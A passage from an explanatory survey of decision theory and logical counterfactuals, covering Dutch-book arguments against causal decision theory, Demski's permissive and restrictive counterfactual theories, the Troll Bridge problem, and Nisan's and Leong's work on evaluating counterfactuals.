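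Huang and Wen (2026) address a different weakness of the impossible-worlds approach, which is that it treats all impossibilities alike. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but if it had atomic number 50 it would presumably still be a metal, and we reach that conclusion by ordinary logic. A theory can't explain this reasoning if it sends every impossible supposition to worlds without logical rules. Their system has three layers: fully possible worlds, worlds that violate the nature of things but obey classical logic, and "anti-logical" worlds where any sentence can be true or false regardless of the others. They prove that the basic system is sound, complete and decidable. An extension requires every supposition to lead to at least one world, so that conditionals with impossible suppositions aren't all true by default.

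An agent would want f() = cooperate to be in the middle layer, where it could go on reasoning. The system's language allows this because it treats a sentence about a program's output as a simple unit, without representing the arithmetic inside it. In such a world the agent can still infer that it gets 2 if both players cooperate. But when f cooperates, g cooperates in some of that layer's worlds and defects in others. A selection function picks the worlds that count for each supposition, and Huang and Wen, like their predecessors, don't specify which worlds it should pick.

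## Whether suppositions must match conditional beliefs

An agent that supposes actions in a separate model can give an action it doesn't take almost any value without contradicting itself. Its conditional beliefs are an obvious check on those values. If it thinks people who take both of Newcomb's boxes nearly always find the closed one empty, perhaps it shouldn't assume that the closed box has an even chance of being full when it considers taking both.

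This check creates a dilemma. If an action's value when the agent supposes it differs from its value when the agent conditions on it, someone can offer the agent bets on which it is certain to lose. But if the agent calculates the first value from the second, it faces the old paradoxes again. It gets 0/0 for any action it is certain not to take, and it refuses to cross the troll's bridge because a proof that crossing is disastrous makes the conditional value of crossing low. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) tries to avoid both problems.

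### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. In an example from *Dutch books coherence and logical consistency*, Alan thinks it 60% likely that all whales are mammals and 50% likely that not all of them are. He will pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if they all are, and 50p for a bet that returns £1 if not. Together the bets cost him £1.10 and return exactly £1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes similar bets against anyone whose betting rates break the axioms of probability. Alan's willingness to accept the bets shows that his beliefs are inconsistent, even if nobody offers them.

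Demski first applied this method to counterfactuals in *Dutch-Booking CDT*. In his example, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will choose and waits for her there. If she follows CDT and is equally likely to choose either city, she thinks while choosing that she has a 50% chance of escaping, so she accepts a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if she survives. Once she has chosen, she conditions on her choice and expects to die, so she sells the bet back for 0.5. She has lost 0.5 whether or not she meets Death.

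*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a single choice on which an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that it predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and its predictions are right 75% of the time. A box that the buyer takes is therefore full only a quarter of the time, so buying loses 25 cents on average. But at least one box is always full, so the agent must think that one of them has at least an even chance of being full. By CDT, that box has an expected value of at least $1.50, so the agent buys it. The paper then extends the case to a Dutch book spread over time.

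A commenter found a case that Demski's early version couldn't handle. An agent can go left, worth 0, or right, worth −10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits, which would lower its payoff by another 1,000. Its counterfactual value for going right is therefore −10, and its conditional value is −1,010. To exploit this difference, the bookie has to give the agent a reason to go right. A bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right unharmed would do that by making right the better choice. But going right would then no longer be a sign of damage, so the two values would no longer differ.

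Demski's revised argument has the bookie sell a bet before the choice and buy it back during the choice. Let C be an action's counterfactual value, E its conditional value and U the agent's actual payoff, and suppose that C is greater than E. The bookie sells a ticket that pays C − U if the agent takes the action, and is void otherwise. (If C − U is negative, the holder pays.)

1. Before choosing, the agent expects the ticket to pay C − E if it takes the action. The ticket is worth that amount times the probability of the action, so the agent buys it at any lower price.
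2. While choosing, the agent uses its counterfactual values. If it considers taking the action, it expects U to be C, and the ticket is worth C − C, or nothing. If it considers any other action, the ticket is void.
3. Whatever it chooses, the agent will therefore sell the ticket back for a small sum.

If E is greater than C, the bookie reverses the payments.

Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. By her counterfactuals, taking both boxes is worth $501,000, and conditional on taking both she expects $11,000. To keep the stakes small, the bookie divides the ticket's payments by 1,000. If she takes both boxes, it pays her $500 when the closed box is empty and costs her $500 when it is full. Before choosing, she values the ticket at

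0.5 × (0.99 × 500 − 0.01 × 500) = $245

and buys it for $200. While choosing, she thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty whatever she does, so the ticket is worth nothing to her and she sells it for $100. She is $100 poorer whichever boxes she takes.

### When the bookie can make these offers

The bookie doesn't need to know what the player will do, only her two values for the action and its probability, all of which she knows too. But the argument makes other assumptions:

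- Before choosing, the agent gives the action a positive probability.
- It values the first offer by its conditional beliefs and the second by its counterfactuals.
- The offers don't change how likely it is to take each action.

The second assumption looks odd because CDT is a rule for choosing, not for forming beliefs. One reader asked why the agent couldn't keep using its ordinary probabilities for bets. It can for the first offer, which it doesn't expect to affect anything. But the second offer is part of the choice. Taking both boxes and selling the ticket is one option, taking both and keeping it is another, and CDT has to rank them by their effects.

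A defender of CDT could say that by the time the player sells, she has learned what she is about to do. Demski replies that the player makes no observation between the two offers. Even if she did learn her choice, she would sell at a loss whatever that choice was, and someone who knows this shouldn't buy.

Agents that take some actions only by accident are a harder case. Suppose an agent always means to go left, but a random exploration step occasionally sends it right. It buys a ticket on going right, then sells it as part of going left, sensibly, since the ticket is now void. When exploration sends it right, it has had no chance to sell, and it still holds a ticket it was right to value. A reader who raised this case concluded that the agent suffers no sure loss. Demski agreed, but replied with a weaker objection than the original, that CDT is supposed to give good advice to every agent,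 including those that don't always follow it, and that its advice here amounts to accepting a Dutch book.

The agent must also be unsure of its action. A player who is certain that she will take both boxes has no conditional value for taking one, and her two values for taking both agree. The bookie's profit shrinks as an action becomes less likely. If the player gave taking both boxes a probability of 1%, she would pay at most about $9.70 for a ticket on it. The five-and-ten agent that is certain to take the 5 can believe anything about the 10 without risk from a bookie. An agent that gives taking the 10 a small positive probability, and expects nothing from it on either measure, is also safe from the bookie. The argument requires only that the two values match, and they can match while both are wrong.

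It also doesn't determine which value should change. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) uses a puzzle about memory loss to construct a Dutch book against CDT, and blames CDT for letting outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence its choice. Escaping a perfect predictor would be an example. But according to Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, some philosophers think that a deliberating agent should treat its actions as giving no evidence about the past. In Newcomb's problem, that would bring the conditional values into line with the causal ones, leaving no difference for the bookie to exploit.

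Another commenter asked why an agent should care about trades that its environment never offers. Demski agreed that this is a weakness of the approach, but he keeps using Dutch books because the principles they support tend to look attractive for other reasons.

### Leaving counterfactuals to the agent

Sam Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT, in a broad sense that covers any theory with separate counterfactuals, physical or logical. Demski resisted the argument for a long time because nobody could say which logical counterfactuals were correct. He later realized that Eisenstat didn't think the question needed an answer. The axioms of probability rule out some combinations of beliefs, such as 60% for rain and 60% for no rain, but they don't determine how likely rain is. On the subjective theory of counterfactuals, an agent may likewise hold almost any counterfactual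 beliefs, and theorists should look for the few constraints that rationality places on them.

Demski calls the most liberal version permissive CDT. Writing C(A | B) for "if B were so, A would be so", its main axiom is:

C(A | B) and B together imply A.

A counterfactual whose "if" part is true must therefore agree with the facts. An agent that believes it would get nothing for taking the 10 dollars can test this belief by taking them, and must give up the belief when it receives the money. The axiom does not constrain counterfactuals about actions the agent never takes. Any further axioms must be weak enough to let an agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

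Permissive CDT has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. The agent experiments only when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up by experimenting. An agent facing the two bills many times would have reason to try the 10 if it thought its low opinion of the 10 might be mistaken, but not if it was sure of that opinion.

In the troll bridge problem, a permissive agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 and still believe that it would get +10 if it crossed. The usual argument relies on inferring "the agent won't choose to cross" from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad", and that inference fails for a permissive agent.

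Demski nevertheless rejects the permissive theory, and Eisenstat eventually came to agree with him. Besides the Dutch book, Demski points to what such an agent fails to learn in a repeated Newcomb's problem. The small box holds $1, and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the big box if it expects the agent to take only that one. The agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor, the market in which traders bet on sentences. Traders who back a physical hypothesis say that the big box's contents don't depend on the choice. Those who back a logical hypothesis say that taking one box pays 10 and taking both pays 1. When the agent is equally likely to do either, the market looks like this:

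| | Physical hypothesis, which sets the price | Logical hypothesis | Price after the agent takes one box and gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of one box | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Payoff of both boxes | 6 | 1 | 11 |

The logical traders correctly predicted the 10 and gain 5 on that bet. But market prices now imply that the big box was full all along, so taking both would have paid 11. The logical traders sold that claim at 6 and lose 5 on it, which cancels their gain. The same happens if the agent takes both boxes. The logical traders correctly predict every payoff the agent receives but never make a profit, so the market doesn't move towards the logical hypothesis.

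Demski leaves open whether a cleverer trader could profit. Eisenstat once argued that the agent's state of mind was reasonable for someone who suspects that the predictor rewards one-boxing only when the agent does it as an experiment. No experiment could refute that suspicion. But Demski wants an agent to be able to learn by trying things, as it should with the two bills, and the physical hypothesis prevents that here.

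### Treating an action as news

The inferential theory, as Demski calls it, goes to the other extreme. On this theory, an agent should reason about an action exactly as it would about a new piece of information. A Bayesian agent updates on the action, and an agent that works by proof adds the action to its axioms. Demski sees this as the intuition behind EDT. The theory leaves no gap between the two values for a bookie to exploit, and it makes the repeated Newcomb's problem easy. A conditional bet on taking both boxes is cancelled if the agent takes only one, so the logical traders get their stake back on that bet and keep their gain on the other.

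The inferential theory fails in the troll bridge problem because an agent who has proved that crossing leads to an explosion must infer the explosion when she adds "I cross" to what she knows. She could avoid this by being a little careless about logic. Demski thinks this idea is worth pursuing, but objects that the carelessness has no independent justification. In every other case, following proofs more strictly saves the agent money, so a rule to be less strict only here looks ad hoc.

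Demski's own proposal is a hybrid, restrictive counterfactual decision theory, in which counterfactual and conditional values agree in reality but may differ inside a hypothesis. Suppose that an agent's values happen to agree at the start, with +10 for crossing and 0 for wading. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The Troll Bridge argument asks what would follow if Q were provable:

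1. The agent would be certain of Q, so its conditional value for crossing would fall to −10.
2. It chooses by its counterfactual value, which a proof of Q doesn't have to change. That value would still be +10.
3. The agent would therefore cross because crossing looked best. That is a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone and the agent would get +10.

In the original argument, an agent that had proved Q could cross only because the chicken rule forced it to, so the bridge blew up and Q was true. Here a proof of Q would not make Q true, so Löb's theorem cannot be applied and the argument no longer yields a proof of Q. The agent's conditional value for crossing stays at +10. The two values differ only on an assumption that never comes true, so no bookie can exploit the difference.

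One might object that the troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two values differ. Demski answers that such a troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide as EDT does, and followers of EDT don't cross. No agent could then cross safely, so staying off the bridge would be the right choice. This answer seems fair, because the original case was disturbing because the agent could simply have walked across.

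The example assumes that the values agree at the start. A full theory must explain why they agree in general without making them equal by definition. Demski suggests either adding axioms to the permissive theory or using a new kind of conditional bet. Traders usually build a bet on A given B from two ordinary bets, one on "A and B" and one that returns the stake if B is false. A proof that B rules out A makes the bet on "A and B" worthless, so it also drives the conditional price to zero. Demski would instead make the conditional bet a basic contract with the same payoffs, whose price doesn't have to follow such proofs. If the agent has never come to harm on the bridge, the price of a bet on a safe crossing could then stay high.

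This means giving up the ratio formula for conditional probability. Philosophers have done so for conditions with probability 0, but as far as Demski knows, they keep the formula wherever it is defined. He would drop it even there. The agent would probably need the chicken rule again, since it learns nothing from a contract that always returns the stake. He doesn't think this would bring back the troll problem, since the agent could still cross because of the contract's price.

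Demski said in 2021 that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out". Readers later asked under his post whether anyone had done the mathematics. One of them sketched a theory under which an agent was supposed to cross the bridge, cooperate with copies of itself and avoid the Dutch book, but the theory had no account of learning, and the reader hadn't fully formalised it. In January 2026, a reader surveyed opinions under *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* and still listed Demski among those who consider the problem unsolved, although the survey quotes nothing from him later than the 2021 remark.

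The clearest progress since then came from Oesterheld and colleagues, including Demski, who define no rewards for untaken options, so their agent has no counterfactual values that could disagree with its conditional ones. They also show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that none is permanently shut out of the auction.

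A losing bidder pays nothing, much as a conditional trader gets the stake back when the condition is false. In Newcomb's problem, a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises the million keeps its promise whenever it wins (if the predictor is perfect), and the agent learns to take one box. If some option guarantees a certain amount, the agent averages at least that much in the long run, so it learns to avoid Dutch books. Only broken promises count against a hypothesis, so a proof can't eliminate one that recommends crossing the troll's bridge. If the troll spares agents that cross because of a winning bid, an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly learns to cross.

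### Judging counterfactuals by their results

Nisan, another writer on the same forums, proposed in *An environment for studying counterfactuals* to test counterfactuals by what happens to the agents that use them. The agent states what it thinks would follow from each action. The environment then carries out the action with the highest expected utility, except in a small share of rounds, when it picks one at random. The agent is scored separately on how accurately it described the results of the action carried out and on how much utility it received.

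Before answering, the agent sees an accurate probability distribution over everything in the problem, including its own behaviour, and an observation that reveals whether the round is random. If it ignores the observation, it can condition on any action, because random rounds give every action a positive probability, but it loses useful information. If it updates on learning that the round isn't random, some actions have probability 0 again.

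Nisan later described an agent that does well by considering many rules for what to hold fixed when supposing an action, and adopting the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a player sees how a coin has landed, says "heads" or "tails", and wins if she is right. If she holds the coin fixed, she says what she sees and always wins. If she holds fixed whether her answer matches the coin, she thinks her answer makes no difference, and if she then answers at random, she wins half the time. She wins more often by holding the coin fixed, although the probabilities alone don't favour either rule.

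Nisan proved that an idealised version of this agent, with reflective oracles, gets as much utility as any agent could, apart from the utility lost to the random rounds. If one round in 10,000 is random, the error in its forecast for the action it takes is below 4% of the highest possible utility with a probability of at least 99%. But the agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and Nisan expects it not to cross the troll's bridge.

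One commenter called the random rounds a hack and thought that an agent should need only the ordinary uncertainty of someone who hasn't finished thinking. Another pointed out that exploring makes sense over many rounds, where the agent can use what it learns, but not when its only purpose is to make a single choice well defined. Nisan agreed that exploration is a hack and treated it as a separate question.

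Accuracy alone can't identify good counterfactuals. An agent that expects 5 from taking the 5 and nothing from taking the 10 will take the 5, receive 5 as it expected, and get full marks for accuracy. The error shows only in its utility, and 5 is a poor result only because the agent would have got 10 with better counterfactuals.

Chris Leong's objection starts from sentences like that one. If counterfactuals are a tool that people adopted because it works, then to justify it we have to imagine using other tools, and the circumstances in which we might use them, which is itself counterfactual reasoning. If counterfactuals are instead built into how people think, we can study them only by using them. Leong concludes that they make sense only from within a counterfactual perspective. Nisan had noticed the same thing in the narrower case of the agent, which rates each rule by the utility it would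 get if it used that rule. Nisan defended this "would" by saying that the agent is a program, and that programs come with a notion of what they would do on other inputs.

That defence is good enough for a programmer, who can run several agents and compare what they actually earn. Leong offered a $1,000 prize for the best discussion of his claim, and the winning essay, *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, makes a similar point about evolution. It argues that people made up counterfactuals, but causality is real. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and what happens to them depends on real causes, so it favours those that reason causally. This process doesn't require counterfactuals, because all the competing organisms exist.

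This answers the charge that the standard is circular, but comparing actual agents doesn't settle which counterfactuals are right, because the result depends on which problems the agents face. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that for almost any two decision theories, there are cases where one does better on average and cases where the other does. Followers of EDT end up richer in Newcomb's problem, but he describes a series of choices in which they predictably do worse than followers of CDT. To favour one theory on its results, we have to decide which problems should count, including ones no agent has yet faced.

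Leong accepts the circle and thinks we have to work inside it. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, he admits that he didn't know how to do this, because any method for handling circular justifications would itself need to be justified from within some point of view. One reader thought the problem wasn't specific to counterfactuals, since every attempt to justify a belief eventually runs into it.
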